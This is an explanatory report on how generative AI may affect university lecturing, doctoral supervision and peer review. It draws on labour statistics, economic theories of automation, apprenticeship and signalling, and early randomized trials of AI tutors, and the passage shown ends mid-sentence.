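# AI in university teaching, thesis supervision and peer review: the evidence on academic jobs, careers and institutions

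## Lecturing, supervision and peer review as academic work

Universities hire academics to teach courses, supervise theses and do research. Journals, conferences and research funders also rely on them for peer review, in which other researchers assess a manuscript or grant proposal before an editor, conference or funder decides on it. Generative AI (systems that produce text, code, speech or images on request) can now do parts of each of these jobs. Most such systems are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions, explain, write and criticise.

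Teaching and reviewing each consist of separate tasks, and a university can automate some and leave others to people. The effect on academic jobs therefore depends on which tasks are automated, who does them now and how they are funded. A department that pays markers by the hour can stop hiring them next term, but it cannot save money this way on work that salaried professors do.

### Lecturing

Lecturers spend only part of their week in front of a class. O*NET OnLine's *Sociology Teachers, Postsecondary*, an entry in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, for example, lists writing syllabi, handouts and assignments, delivering lectures, running discussions, setting and marking exams, keeping records of attendance and grades, holding office hours, and advising students on courses and careers. The entry does not list pastoral care by name, but lecturers often learn during office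 hours that a student is ill or about to drop out. Marking involves two different tasks, writing comments that help a student improve and giving a grade that the university has to vouch for.

In large courses, teaching assistants (TAs) do much of the marking and question-answering. They are graduate students, or sometimes undergraduates, paid by the university. O*NET OnLine's *Teaching Assistants, Postsecondary* puts their number in the United States at 193,600 in 2024, with median pay of $44,930 a year. Their duties range from copying handouts and answering students' email to leading discussion sections, and some TAs teach whole undergraduate courses.

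Many lecturers have little more job security than their assistants. Contingent faculty are university teachers on part-time or fixed-term contracts without tenure (a permanent post that the university can end only for serious cause) or a path to it. They made up 68.2% of US faculty in fall 2023, according to the *Annual Report on the Economic Status of the Profession Now Available* (2026) from the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). The AAUP campaigns for tenure, but its count uses federal data. The contingent share was about 47% in 1987, according to the AAUP's *Data Snapshot*, and most of the increase since then came decades before LLMs. The share now ranges from about 51% at the most research-intensive universities to about 83% at associate's colleges, which mainly offer two-year degrees. Nearly half of all faculty work part time.

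These figures count appointments, not classroom hours, so a part-timer who teaches one course counts as much as a professor who teaches four. They exclude medical schools and for-profit colleges, and they count graduate student employees separately, including those who teach courses alone. The share of teaching done by people without tenure could therefore be higher or lower than 68%.

Colleges paid part-time teachers an average of $4,093 for a standard three-credit course in 2024–25, and fewer than a third of institutions contributed to medical insurance or a pension for any of them. About 76% of part-time contingent teachers had short contracts with no provision for renewal. A university that wanted to replace some of its teaching with software could let those contracts expire without dismissing anyone, but it would save only about $4,000 in pay per course. Tenured professors cost far more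 but are much harder to remove.

Tuition fees and the state pay for this work, in proportions that vary widely. The OECD's *How is tertiary education financed?* reports that private sources supplied almost one-third of the funding of tertiary institutions across its mostly rich member countries in 2022, and that about two-thirds of this private money came from households. Government sources covered 94% of spending in Norway and 43% in the United Kingdom. These totals include research, which takes about half of the spending in Denmark and Sweden, so the shares for teaching alone may differ.

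### Supervision

Supervision matters most for an academic career at doctoral level, though students also write theses for bachelor's and master's degrees. The UK Council for Graduate Education's *Good Supervisory Practice Framework* sets out ten criteria for the role. Supervisors recruit candidates and introduce them to research. They encourage reluctant writers to produce drafts, comment on those drafts, and keep the project to the three or four years that sponsors now expect. They also watch for problems in candidates' personal lives, prepare them for the final examination, and help publish the findings.

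Some of this work consists of explanation and criticism, such as teaching a statistical method or pointing out that chapter three contradicts chapter one. Choosing a problem is less clearly defined, because the supervisor has to guess what is new, what the field will care about and what a beginner can finish in time. Supervisors also vouch for their students. O*NET OnLine puts letters of recommendation last on its task list, below talks to community groups, which understates their importance. A letter carries weight because its author has watched the student work for years and has a reputation to lose. The same is true when a supervisor introduces a student to a future employer or brings them into a collaboration. Software can draft the letter, but it has no professional reputation to back the recommendation.

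Established academics usually hold formal responsibility for supervision. Over the last three decades, British universities have moved from single supervisors towards pairs and teams. Postdoctoral researchers and older doctoral students often teach methods day to day. The UK Council for Graduate Education has a separate level of recognition for people early in their careers and for those who supervise "informally".

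Supervisors get junior research labour and shared credit on papers, but not normally a fee for each thesis. Their students live on a stipend, a wage or savings. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support* covers 51,407 people who finished a US doctorate in 2024. The main source was research assistantships and traineeships for 36.1% of them, fellowships and grants for 24.2%, teaching assistantships for 20.4%, and their own resources for 15.0%.

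The averages hide large differences between disciplines. Teaching assistantships were the main source of financial support for 63.1% of new doctorate recipients in mathematics and statistics and 39.6% in the humanities, but only 10.3% in engineering, where 60.6% relied mainly on research assistantships. If software took over marking and problem classes, a mathematics department would lose its usual reason for paying its doctoral students. An engineering department would be much less affected, but more exposed to software that does the work of research assistants.

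### Peer review

A reviewer reads a manuscript closely, reports on its strengths and weaknesses, and often recommends that the editor, who makes the decision, accept it, reject it or ask for changes. *Ethical Guidelines for Peer Reviewers* (2017), published by the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a charity that advises journals, describes the job as commenting on "the quality and rigour of the work". At large conferences, a senior researcher called an area chair reads the reviews of a paper and recommends acceptance or rejection to the people who make the decision.

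Finding errors is the part of a review that outsiders can check most easily, since a proof either holds or fails and a sample either supports a conclusion or does not. Editors also want advice on a paper's importance, which has no such test. Two competent reviewers can agree on every fact in a paper and still disagree about whether anyone needs to read it. Reviewers also have personal duties. COPE tells them to keep the manuscript confidential, to write the report themselves unless the journal has agreed to a helper, and to name anyone who helped. COPE wrote these rules with students and colleagues in mind, but they also apply to a reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a chatbot.

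Journals seldom pay for any of this. Some medical journals pay statistical reviewers, and some finance journals pay for quick reports. Otherwise reviewers work for nothing, or more exactly on time that their universities probably cover through salaries. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimated how much time that is. They began with the 4.7 million articles that the Dimensions database lists for 2020. They assumed that journals accept 55% of the manuscripts they send out for review, which implies another 3.85 million that reviewers read and journals turned down. An accepted paper gets three reviews in their model, two in the first round and one in the second, and a rejected paper gets two:

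3 × 4.70 million + 2 × 3.85 million ≈ 21.8 million reviews

Reviewers spent about 130 million hours on peer reviews in 2020, assuming six hours per review. This equals roughly 74,000 full-time jobs at the US working year of 1,767 hours that Aczel and colleagues use. They valued each hour at the average hourly salary of a postdoctoral researcher and a full professor, which is $69.25 in the United States. By this method, the time of US-based reviewers was worth just over $1.5 billion, compared with about $627 million for China and $391 million for the United Kingdom.

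The six-hour figure comes from a 2009 survey in which reviewers recalled how long their last review had taken. Other surveys produced a median of 5 hours and an average of 8.5, and the Austrian social scientists in *The political economy of academic publishing* reported 7.35. The conclusion holds across that range, but the total varies from 109 to 185 million hours. Aczel and colleagues think their figure is too low, because no database covers every journal and they left out the work of editors.

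The dollar estimate is less certain than the estimate of hours because it depends on who does the reviewing. Editors send a disproportionate number of requests to senior researchers, according to Aczel and colleagues, but Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, writes that graduate students, postdocs and junior professors do much of the work. Both can be right, because the invited reviewer does not always write the report. About three quarters of respondents to a survey by McDowell, Knutsen and colleagues (2019), in *Co-reviewing and ghostwriting by early-career researchers in the peer review of manuscripts*, had reviewed jointly with someone else. A less creditable form of this is ghostwriting, in which a junior researcher writes the report for a supervisor and the editor never learns the junior's name. Where doctoral students do the reviewing, an hourly rate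 halfway between a postdoc's and a professor's is too high.

Replacing reviewers with software would also not save anyone $1.5 billion. Journals do not pay reviewers' wages, so the gain would go to universities, as hours their staff could spend on other work. *The limitations to our understanding of peer review* argues that universities already systematically undervalue reviewing when they hire and promote.

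### The career ladder and prestige

The academic career ladder is the sequence of posts from doctoral student to professor, each of which trains people for the next. In the United States it usually runs from the doctorate to one or more temporary postdoctoral research posts, then to an assistant professorship on the tenure track and, after a review some years later, to tenure. Postdoctoral posts have become more important, and the AAUP describes them as in effect a new tier of employment before the tenure track.

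Graduate students get much of their academic training from routine work. A TA who marks a hundred exam scripts finds out what students misunderstand, and a doctoral student who drafts a review with a supervisor learns what an editor wants to know. If software took over these tasks, students could lose that training even if they kept their stipends. Senior academic posts were already scarce. The AAUP reports that between 2002 and 2023 the number of US graduate students employed in teaching or research grew by over 40%, while the number of tenured posts grew by about 6% and the number of tenure-track posts fell by about 7%.

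When many candidates apply for few posts, committees look for shortcuts. One is prestige, the standing of a university, journal or person, which others use as a sign of quality they cannot check directly. Degrees get prestige from the university that awarded them, and articles from the journal that accepted them. A journal's prestige rests largely on the belief that its reviewers screen out weak work, so reviewers' unpaid work helps support the reputations of journals and, through them, of authors.

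Wapman, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention*, examined tenure-track faculty employed between 2011 and 2020 at every US university that grants doctorates, and found stark inequality in how many of them each university had trained. Earlier studies found that about 80% of posts went to graduates of 20% of institutions. Lievers, Goggins and Arsenault (2026), in *An analysis of doctoral prestige and faculty composition*, found nearly the same split in Canadian mechanical engineering, where 22% of institutions had trained 78% of more than 1,100 faculty members. Large departments produce more doctors, and famous ones may attract or train better researchers, so this concentration does not prove that committees hire on the name alone.

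### AI systems, substitution and effect sizes

By late 2026 the leading LLMs can draft a syllabus with slides and problem sets, explain the material in text or speech at any hour, mark work against set criteria, and comment on a whole thesis draft within minutes. An AI tutor is an LLM set up to explain material and give students practice and feedback, often limited to one course's content. AI can clearly review papers quickly, but its judgement is more doubtful. Verma describes how the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, after submissions doubled in a year, produced an AI review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, alongside at least two human reviews per paper. At six hours per review, people would have needed about 138,000 hours to do the same work. In Verma's own test, however, four of six older OpenAI models accepted nearly every paper they were given.

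Substitution happens when AI does a task that an institution would otherwise have employed or asked a person to do. In augmentation, AI helps a person who still does the task and is responsible for it. Suppose a course normally has two TAs to mark 200 essays. It is substitution if the department lets software mark the essays and hires no TAs, and augmentation if the TAs start from the software's draft comments, read the essays and sign off every grade. Augmentation can still eliminate a job. If TAs mark twice as fast, the department can hire one instead of two, or set twice as many essays. Economic models of automation try to predict which it will choose. An AI tutor that answers questions at two in the morning may replace nobody if no one was on duty then.

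Exposure is an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, not a forecast of job losses. The two TAs' exposure is the same whether the department keeps both or neither.

Trials of AI in teaching usually report their results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average:

effect size = (average score with AI − average score without AI) ÷ SD

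If students without an AI tutor average 60 points on an exam, with a standard deviation (SD) of 10, and students with one average 62, the effect is 0.2 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, a student at the 50th percentile would move to about the 58th. Researchers can use SDs to compare exams with different scales, but the size of the effect in SDs depends on who sat the exam. In an honours class whose scores have an SD of 5 points, the same two-point gain would be 0.4 SD.

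## Economic and labour theory: what cheaper teaching and reviewing would change

Economists have theories about whether a department whose TAs mark faster will employ fewer TAs or set more work, and about how pay, training and reputations then change. They developed most of these theories for factories, law firms and concert halls. The theories fit universities imperfectly, partly because many universities cannot set their own fees.

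### Displaced tasks and new ones

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines (the displacement effect), so a smaller share of what the employer earns goes on wages. But automation also makes the product cheaper, and if customers then buy much more of it, the employer may need more people for the tasks that remain. Technology can also create new tasks that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect), which always raises the demand for labour in the paper's model.

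Suppose a course costs $20,000 in staff time, half of it for marking, and the university buys software that does all the marking for $1,000. The course now costs $11,000 and takes half as many paid hours, so total hours recover only if the university teaches twice as many students. If it passes on the whole saving, fees fall by 45%, and doubling enrolment requires a price elasticity of demand of about 1.2 (each 1% fall in price brings in about 1.2% more students). If the software costs $8,000 instead, fees fall by only 10%, and the elasticity would have to be about 6.6. Software that costs only slightly less than the teaching assistants it replaces, which economists call "so-so" automation, is therefore worse for employment than software that is almost free.

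A university may also keep the saving or spend it on something else. In Norway, the state covers nearly all the cost, so universities have hardly any fees to cut, and the ministry decides how many students to fund. Peer review has no price, so if AI halves the time a review takes, reviewers can go back to their own research, or editors can ask them for twice as many reviews. AI also makes manuscripts easier to write, so total reviewing hours could rise even as each review gets quicker.

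New tasks could include checking a sample of the software's marks, holding oral exams to find out whether students understand the essays they handed in, and keeping a course's AI tutor up to date. There may not be enough of this work to replace the work AI takes over. Using industry-level data, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute three decades of slower employment growth to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. To test the theory on universities, researchers would need paid hours per student, broken down by task, before and after a department adopts AI, because headcounts alone can't separate these effects.

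The task model works best where an employer can remove one task from a job without affecting the rest. A summary of a talk from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance describes work by the economist Luis Garicano and colleagues on jobs whose tasks are hard to separate. Some tasks have to happen together, or the knowledge gained in one helps with another, or an employer can only judge the results of the whole job. Radiology is the standard example. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI would displace radiologists, but the specialty is still among the best paid and is hiring at record levels, because radiologists also consult surgeons, talk to patients and decide hard cases. Doctoral supervision also looks strongly bundled, unlike marking multiple-choice tests for a course of 600.

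### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s William Baumol and William Bowen explained why some services keep getting more expensive even when they become no less efficient. Their example, as Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* retells it, was the string quartet, which still needs four players and the same amount of time as in Beethoven's day. Other industries have become far more productive and pay higher wages, so the quartet has to pay more too or lose its players to better-paid jobs. In *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?*, Helland and Tabarrok calculate that a 40-minute quartet takes about 2.66 hours of labour, which at the average American production wage cost $3.02 in 1826 and $70.33 in 2010, about 23 times as much.

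A lecture works in much the same way. Suppose productivity in the rest of the economy and all wages, including lecturers', grow by 2% a year, while a lecturer teaches the same number of students as before. The cost of teaching relative to other goods after *t* years is then

relative cost = 1.02^t

which reaches 2 after 35 years. Now suppose that in year 35 software takes over half of the work at no charge. The relative cost drops from 2 back to 1. But the remaining half still consists of human time, wages still grow by 2% a year, and by year 70 the relative cost is 2 again. Without the software it would have been 4, so the university is still better off. It has saved half the cost, but it has not slowed the growth. To keep the relative cost flat, the university would have to cut the human hours per student by about 2% every year, for as long as wages kept rising.

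"Disease" is a misleading name for this effect. Cochrane (2019), an economist commenting on Helland and Tabarrok's book, points out that musicians earn more because the value of their output has risen, even though their physical output has stayed the same. In the example above, incomes also double in 35 years, so an hour of teaching costs a student the same share of income as before. Universities have trouble only if students and governments refuse to increase their spending in line with their incomes.

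Researchers disagree about whether Baumol's effect explains the past rise in college costs. Helland and Tabarrok think it does. Andrew Gillen, an analyst at the Texas Public Policy Foundation, argues in Education Next's *Does the Baumol Effect Explain Rising College Costs?* that it explains little. American colleges had 14.8 students per faculty member in 1999 and 14 in 2017, so by this crude measure productivity stagnated, as the theory requires. But faculty pay rose by only 9% after inflation between 1970 and 2016, less than the theory predicts. Spending on faculty salaries rose by $568 per student between 1999 and 2015, while total spending rose by $5,556 per student, so other spending accounted for about 90% of the increase.

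Gillen leaves out benefits, and his averages don't show that universities replaced many tenured staff with contingent faculty over this period. That shift may be how they avoided paying the rising wages Baumol predicted. Even so, Gillen's figures suggest that AI could save only a limited amount, because faculty salaries made up $5,981 of the $28,502 spent per student in 2015. Free software that halved the faculty salary bill would have cut spending per student by about 10%, or less if professors kept their research time.

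If Baumol's mechanism holds, teaching costs per student at a university that adopts AI should drop and then resume growing at their old rate. A lasting fall in the growth rate would mean that AI had turned teaching into an industry with rising productivity. Researchers would need about a decade of accounts to distinguish the two outcomes.

### Lectures that anyone can copy

Recording lets Baumol's string quartet reach far more people than fit in one concert hall. In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen described how such markets affect pay. Garicano (2025), in the lecture slides *AI and the Future of Talent*, gives Rosen's two conditions for a superstar market. The first is that quantity cannot make up for quality, so ten mediocre lectures are no substitute for one excellent one. The second is that technology lets one performance serve a huge audience at little extra cost. When both hold, a small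 advantage in talent brings a large advantage in income. Garicano thinks AI extends this effect from performances to expert judgement.

Recorded lectures by star teachers could draw students away from local teachers, or they could make local teachers more useful. Acemoglu, David Laibson and John List argued for the more hopeful outcome in 2014, treating recorded lectures and face-to-face teaching as complements. A teacher with free access to an excellent lecture on supply and demand can stop giving a worse one and spend the hour on discussion and on students who are stuck. They argued that this makes each hour of the teacher's time more valuable, and that students at poorly resourced colleges gain the most.

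Hoxby (2014), in *The Economics of Online Postsecondary Education*, expected the answer to depend on the kind of university. She compared American colleges that admit anyone with a high-school diploma with the most selective universities, and asked what massive open online courses (MOOCs) would do to each. The data are mostly from the 2000s, but the contrast is stark:

| | Open-admission colleges | Most selective universities |
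|---|---|---|
| Courses on standard textbook material | 36% | under 20% |
| Courses using multiple-choice exams | 70% | 25% |
| Instructors with a PhD | 13% | 76% |
| Freshmen who meet faculty informally | 29% | 89% |

Hoxby concluded that MOOCs could replace a good share of the teaching at open-admission colleges, because these colleges sell a fairly standard service for payment up front. At selective universities, she thought MOOCs could replace little beyond introductory "service" courses such as calculus and statistics. Universities often give these courses to staff off the tenure track, or use them to provide work for graduate students in mathematics and statistics.

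Hoxby also thought MOOCs could ruin selective universities financially. Students there pay on average only about 20% of the cost of their education, and past and present donations cover the rest. She compares these universities to venture capitalists because they invest heavily in each student and collect decades later from grateful alumni. She imagines one student who pays for four years at Harvard and takes 32 online courses, and another who takes the same 32 from home for perhaps a few hundred dollars. The paying student may end up feeling like a "mug" and not donate as a graduate.

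Earlier waves of online education offer a partial test. Deming, Lovenheim and Patterson, in *The Competitive Effects of Online Education* (2016), found that after a regulatory change in 2006 let online institutions expand, local colleges that had faced little competition lost enrolment relative to others. The losses were concentrated at private non-selective colleges, roughly where Hoxby would expect them. Public colleges increased their spending on teaching per student, which fits the hopeful case better. Joshua Goodman, Julia Melkers and Amanda Pallais found that a low-cost online master's degree in computer science mostly attracted mid-career Americans who would not otherwise have enrolled. According to the extract in Marginal Revolution's *On-line education increases total enrollment and reaches new groups* (2016), they expected the programme alone to raise the yearly number of American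 master's degrees in the subject by about 7%.

AI changes two of Hoxby's premises. She assumed that no one could answer each student's questions or comment on each essay in a course for 100,000 people, and an AI tutor can do both. She also expected star lecturers to end up with most of the profits, as film stars did once audiences came for them rather than for the studio. But if an LLM explains calculus as well as the star does, the star has less bargaining power, and the money may go to the software company or to students through lower fees. Her argument about alumni is less affected, since it depends on whether graduates feel they owe the university something.

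### Training paid for in routine work

A doctoral student who runs a supervisor's experiments is partly exchanging labour for training. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano explains this exchange using the economist Gary Becker's observation that employers are reluctant to pay for skills that a worker can take to a rival. Junior jobs get round the problem because juniors, while they learn, do useful routine work for less than it is worth. If AI does the routine work for almost nothing, then, as Luis Rayo puts it in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing."

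AI can also make a fully trained person more productive, which makes training more valuable. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model the race between the two effects. They define an expertise leverage ratio:

ratio = output of a fully trained graduate ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

If the ratio is above Euler's number, *e* ≈ 2.718, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI. Below *e*, training gets shorter and may collapse. An earlier version by Garicano and Rayo divides the graduate's output with AI by the output of AI alone. The two definitions are close, because a novice who is just better than the AI produces only slightly more than it does.

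A stripped-down version of the model shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a supervisor keeps everything a student produces, pays no wage, and cannot stop the student leaving with whatever they have learned so far. The supervisor then has to teach gradually, so that finishing is always worth at least as much to the student as leaving. Let *S* be the student's yearly output when useful work begins, *P* the yearly output of a fully trained researcher, and *r* the rate at which both people discount the future. Under these assumptions the student's output grows at rate *r*, and training lasts

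training time = ln(P ÷ S) ÷ r

The growth in output cancels the discounting, so each year of training is worth *S* to the supervisor in today's terms, and the whole period is worth *S* × training time. A higher *S* means better work, but the student leaves sooner. The supervisor gains most when *P* ÷ *S* = *e*, which gives a training time of 1 ÷ *r*.

AI sets a minimum for *S*, because a student who produces less than the AI does alone is of no use to the supervisor. The supervisor has to teach the student up to the AI's level before getting anything back. If *P* is more than *e* times the AI's output, this minimum is below the point where the supervisor would have started anyway, so AI changes nothing. The illustrative figures below use an *r* of 20% a year, so training without AI lasts five years and is worth 184 units to the supervisor.

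| Yearly output of AI alone | Yearly output of trained researcher with AI | Ratio | Training time (years) | Value to supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 184 |
| 50 | 100 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 173 |
| 80 | 100 | 1.25 | 1.1 | 89 |
| 80 | 200 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 367 |

Falling slightly below the threshold does little harm, since the supervisor loses only about 6% at a ratio of 2. At 1.25 the loss is about half, and if it costs 100 units to recruit a student and get them started, the supervisor will stop taking students. In the last row, AI has doubled what an expert can produce, and training is twice as profitable as before even though the ratio is still below *e*. A ratio above *e* is therefore sufficient for training to survive, but not necessary.

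A real doctorate differs from this model in ways that mostly protect the student. Many doctoral students get a stipend, often from a funder that wants trained researchers and does not need their labour. A student who leaves after three years has no degree, so supervisors have less reason to ration what they teach. Universities also expect professors to supervise whether or not they benefit from it. The model applies best to students who live on research or teaching assistantships, which are the main source of support for more than half of new doctorate recipients in the United States. Researchers could therefore test whether AI is destroying the apprenticeship bargain by checking whether the number of doctoral places that depend on assistantships falls faster than the number funded by fellowships in the same field.

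According to Kellogg Insight, Garicano and Rayo use the same reasoning to suggest that apprentices could accept lower pay for longer after training, or that governments could subsidise training through grants or loans. For a mathematics department whose doctoral students live on teaching assistantships, the equivalent would be to turn those posts into fellowships, which someone would have to fund.

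*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) shows that counting junior posts may miss part of the damage from automation. In Ide's model, novices acquire the skill of the expert they work with, so they compete for the best experts. They have no savings and cannot borrow against future earnings, because knowledge cannot serve as collateral, so they can offer only their labour in exchange for training. When machines take over routine tasks, the best experts need fewer novices, and the rest go to weaker mentors. Total output rises immediately, but the best practices spread more slowly and later growth can suffer. For example, if ten leading laboratories each take four doctoral students instead of six, and the other twenty students train elsewhere, the national count of doctoral students does not change.

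The opposite can also happen. If AI saves leading professors enough supervision time, they may take on more students, and good methods would then spread faster. Ide reads the early evidence on AI as closer to displacement, but concedes there is little direct evidence on where displaced juniors go. Gathering that evidence in universities would mean tracking students by supervisor.

Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, applies similar ideas to the academic "pre-doc", a research assistant in economics or a related field who works for a professor at low pay in the hope of a strong recommendation letter for doctoral programmes. In Wang's model, professors who want as many papers as possible automate the routine work and hire assistants to manage projects, while those who want a few outstanding papers use AI to support a small team of assistants with good ideas. Demand for assistants can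 therefore rise or fall, depending on the professor's goals and on whether AI mainly replaces assistants or makes them more productive.

### Signals that cost nothing to send

Wang's assistants work mainly for the letter, because doctoral programmes cannot see who will become a good researcher. The economist Michael Spence analysed this kind of problem in 1973. A signal, such as a degree or a polished paper, tells an employer something only if it is harder for weak candidates to produce than for strong ones:

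cost to a strong candidate < value of the prize < cost to a weak candidate

Suppose a doctoral place is worth 10 units of effort to any applicant, and a polished writing sample takes a strong applicant 4 units and a weak one 15. Only strong applicants write one, so the committee can tell who is strong. If AI reduces the effort to 1 unit for strong applicants and 2 for weak ones, everybody sends a polished sample. The committee no longer learns anything from it, but no applicant dares to leave it out.

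Wang adds a fixed number of places. With 20 places and 40 strong-looking applications, each has a 50% chance. If AI raises the number of strong-looking applications to 100, each one's chance falls to 20%, although every applicant has become more productive. Wang calls this a signalling arms race and shows that assistants can end up worse off. Wang also describes "effort laundering", in which an assistant hands in excellent AI-generated work after little thought and the professor can no longer judge the assistant's ability from it.

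Wang expects letters of recommendation to put more weight on creative work that the professor has watched the assistant do. Wang also recommends disclosure of AI use, oral examinations and a limited number of replication checks. All of these take up senior staff time, so assessment could become more expensive as AI makes writing easier. Committees with less time might rely more on the name of the applicant's university or supervisor, which AI cannot produce. Peer review has the same weakness, because editors can no longer take a long, careful report as a sign of a careful reviewer.

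Less may be lost than this suggests if polished writing was already a poor signal of quality. Writing fluent English takes a native speaker little effort and a strong researcher from Jakarta a great deal, so committees that rewarded polish were partly rewarding birthplace. If AI could judge a paper's quality reliably and cheaply, committees would not need signals at all. The theory predicts that polish will become a weaker sign of quality as AI use spreads, and that committees will rely more on interviews, work done under observation and prestige. Researchers can check the first prediction against publication records.

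### Technology as a way to cut and control staff

The theories so far assume that universities adopt AI because it does some task well enough at a lower price. Labour-process theory, which goes back to Marx, starts instead from the conflict between managers and workers over pay, pace and control. The historian David Noble applied it to online courses in his late-1990s essay "Digital Diploma Mills". He argued that once professors put their teaching material online, administrators could take control of it, hire cheaper people to deliver it, and watch staff more closely, whether or not the courses were good.

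Ulises Mejias, a communication scholar at the State University of New York at Oswego, makes a similar argument about AI in the AAUP's *Artificial Intelligence as a Threat to Academic Labor*. He fears that AI will raise productivity expectations, make research less trustworthy and distance teachers from students. He also writes that generative AI cannot reason, which is hard to defend given what the leading systems now do. His labour argument does not depend on that claim, and AI that works well arguably gives managers a stronger case for cutting posts.

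Schneider (2025), in *What if I Were an AI professor?*, describes how the mechanism would work for a salaried academic. Answering email takes about 30% of his working time, and he thinks he could automate about three days of work a week. He doesn't expect to keep that time, because his employer would either give him other work or ask why it was paying him for those days. Academics who raise their output also change what counts as normal. If a university asks for one paper a year and AI makes four possible, a colleague who publishes four gets the promotion.

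Carrigan, in *What will a radical wave of automation look like in higher education?*, expects pressure to automate to come from university finances. British universities depend on international master's students, while the real value of domestic fees is falling and borrowing costs are rising. Carrigan expects managers to see automation as a way to balance their budgets. The effects would differ by rank, since professors with secure posts can use AI to free themselves for interesting work while routine tasks move down to postdocs and junior lecturers. Universities may also appear to save money by replacing administrative staff with chatbots, while leaving academics and students to do the rest of the work themselves.

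As often stated, the theory is hard to refute because its supporters can count both job cuts and heavier workloads as evidence for it. It can be tested where its predictions differ from those of the other theories. If it is right, universities should adopt AI where budgets are tight and contracts weak, even when trials show that students learn less. Teachers who get AI tools should end up with more students or more duties rather than shorter hours. It would count against the theory if universities dropped systems that taught badly, or formally reduced teaching loads to reflect the time saved.

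### Where the theories conflict

The task model and labour-process theory disagree most sharply about quality. In the task model, a department that replaces good TAs with bad software loses students or reputation and eventually reverses the decision. A labour-process theorist replies that students are slow to notice bad teaching, while managers gain from cheaper staff straight away. The outcome probably depends on how well students can judge the teaching they pay for. Poor teaching can go on for years on a degree with no external test, whereas students at an open-admission college who need a certificate from an outside body will find out when they sit the exam.

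Reinstatement looks weaker once training is taken into account. New tasks such as checking AI-generated marks or spotting a subtle error in an AI-written proof may keep total employment up, but they suit people who already know the subject. A university could employ as many academics as before and still have fewer posts in which a beginner learns the job. A forecast that holds people's skills fixed will miss this loss of training. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models the whole economy with workers who gain skill through the tasks they perform. In the model, the share of automated tasks and the promotion of workers to managers are determined together.

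Baumol's mechanism and the apprenticeship model also have different implications for junior staff. For Baumol, human time becomes more valuable as everything else gets cheaper, so work that AI cannot do should pay better. For Garicano and Rayo, that is little help to someone who cannot yet do such work. Pay can therefore rise for established academics while beginners have fewer ways into the profession.

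The effect of higher productivity depends on what is scarce. In the task model, AI that helps researchers write more papers is a gain if society wants more research. But when researchers compete for a fixed number of tenure-track posts, as in Wang's tournament, much of the extra output only raises the standard everyone has to meet. Academic hiring looks more like the tournament, since graduate student numbers have grown much faster than tenured posts.

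| Theory | Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Task model | Paid hours per student fall in automated tasks and rise in new ones; total hours fall unless enrolment or new tasks make up the difference | Hours fall equally in tasks AI can and cannot do |
| Cost disease | Teaching costs per student drop once, then grow at the old rate | Growth in costs stays lower for a decade or more |
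| Copied lectures | Standard courses at non-selective colleges lose teachers first; if lectures and local teaching are complements, in-person hours and pay rise instead | Selective universities lose as much teaching as non-selective ones |
| Apprenticeship | Assistantship-funded doctoral places shrink faster than fellowships; in Ide's version, students move to weaker supervisors | Leading supervisors take more students as AI improves |
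| Signalling | Polish says less about quality; committees rely more on interviews, watched work and prestige | Polished writing predicts quality as well as before |
| Labour process | Adoption follows tight budgets and weak contracts, even where students learn less; workloads rise | Universities drop poor systems and give staff the time saved |

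## Experiments with AI tutors, AI lectures and human tutorials in university courses

Most of the theories above assume that software can take over part of a course without students learning much less. Researchers have tested this assumption in randomized trials, which assign the AI to students or classes at random. The groups start out alike on average, so a later gap in exam scores probably comes from the AI. To test whether AI can replace the teaching part of academic jobs, a trial must compare students who used the AI with students who had a teacher instead. If every student kept the teacher, even a large gain is no evidence that the course could run without a teacher.

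### AI in place of a teacher

The best-known test of replacing a class with an AI tutor took place in Physical Sciences 2, an introductory physics course at Harvard. Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and three colleagues published the trial in 2025 as *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*. They gave 194 students two lessons in successive weeks. Half of the students studied the first lesson at home with an AI tutor while the other half went to class, and the groups swapped for the second lesson. The class was a demanding comparison because it used active learning, in which students work on problems together with staff on hand, and this usually teaches more than a lecture. On short tests after each lesson, students showed gains more than twice as large with the AI tutor as in class. They spent a median of 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with 60 in class. They also reported higher engagement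 and motivation with the tutor, according to a summary in *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*.

Miller told Harvard's news service (2024) that the result was "shocking, and super exciting", because the course was already very well taught. The AI tutor replaced an hour of teaching, but the researchers had tailored it to the course, and people taught the rest of the term. The study covered only two lessons and tested students straight afterwards, so it cannot show what they would remember in a final exam or whether they would still be using the tutor late in the term. Kestin and colleagues wanted AI to introduce new material at home, so that teachers could spend class time on harder problems and projects. A commentator in the University of Virginia's *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning in Introductory Physics* recommends the same arrangement, which is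 close to what Acemoglu, Laibson and List hoped for from recorded lectures.

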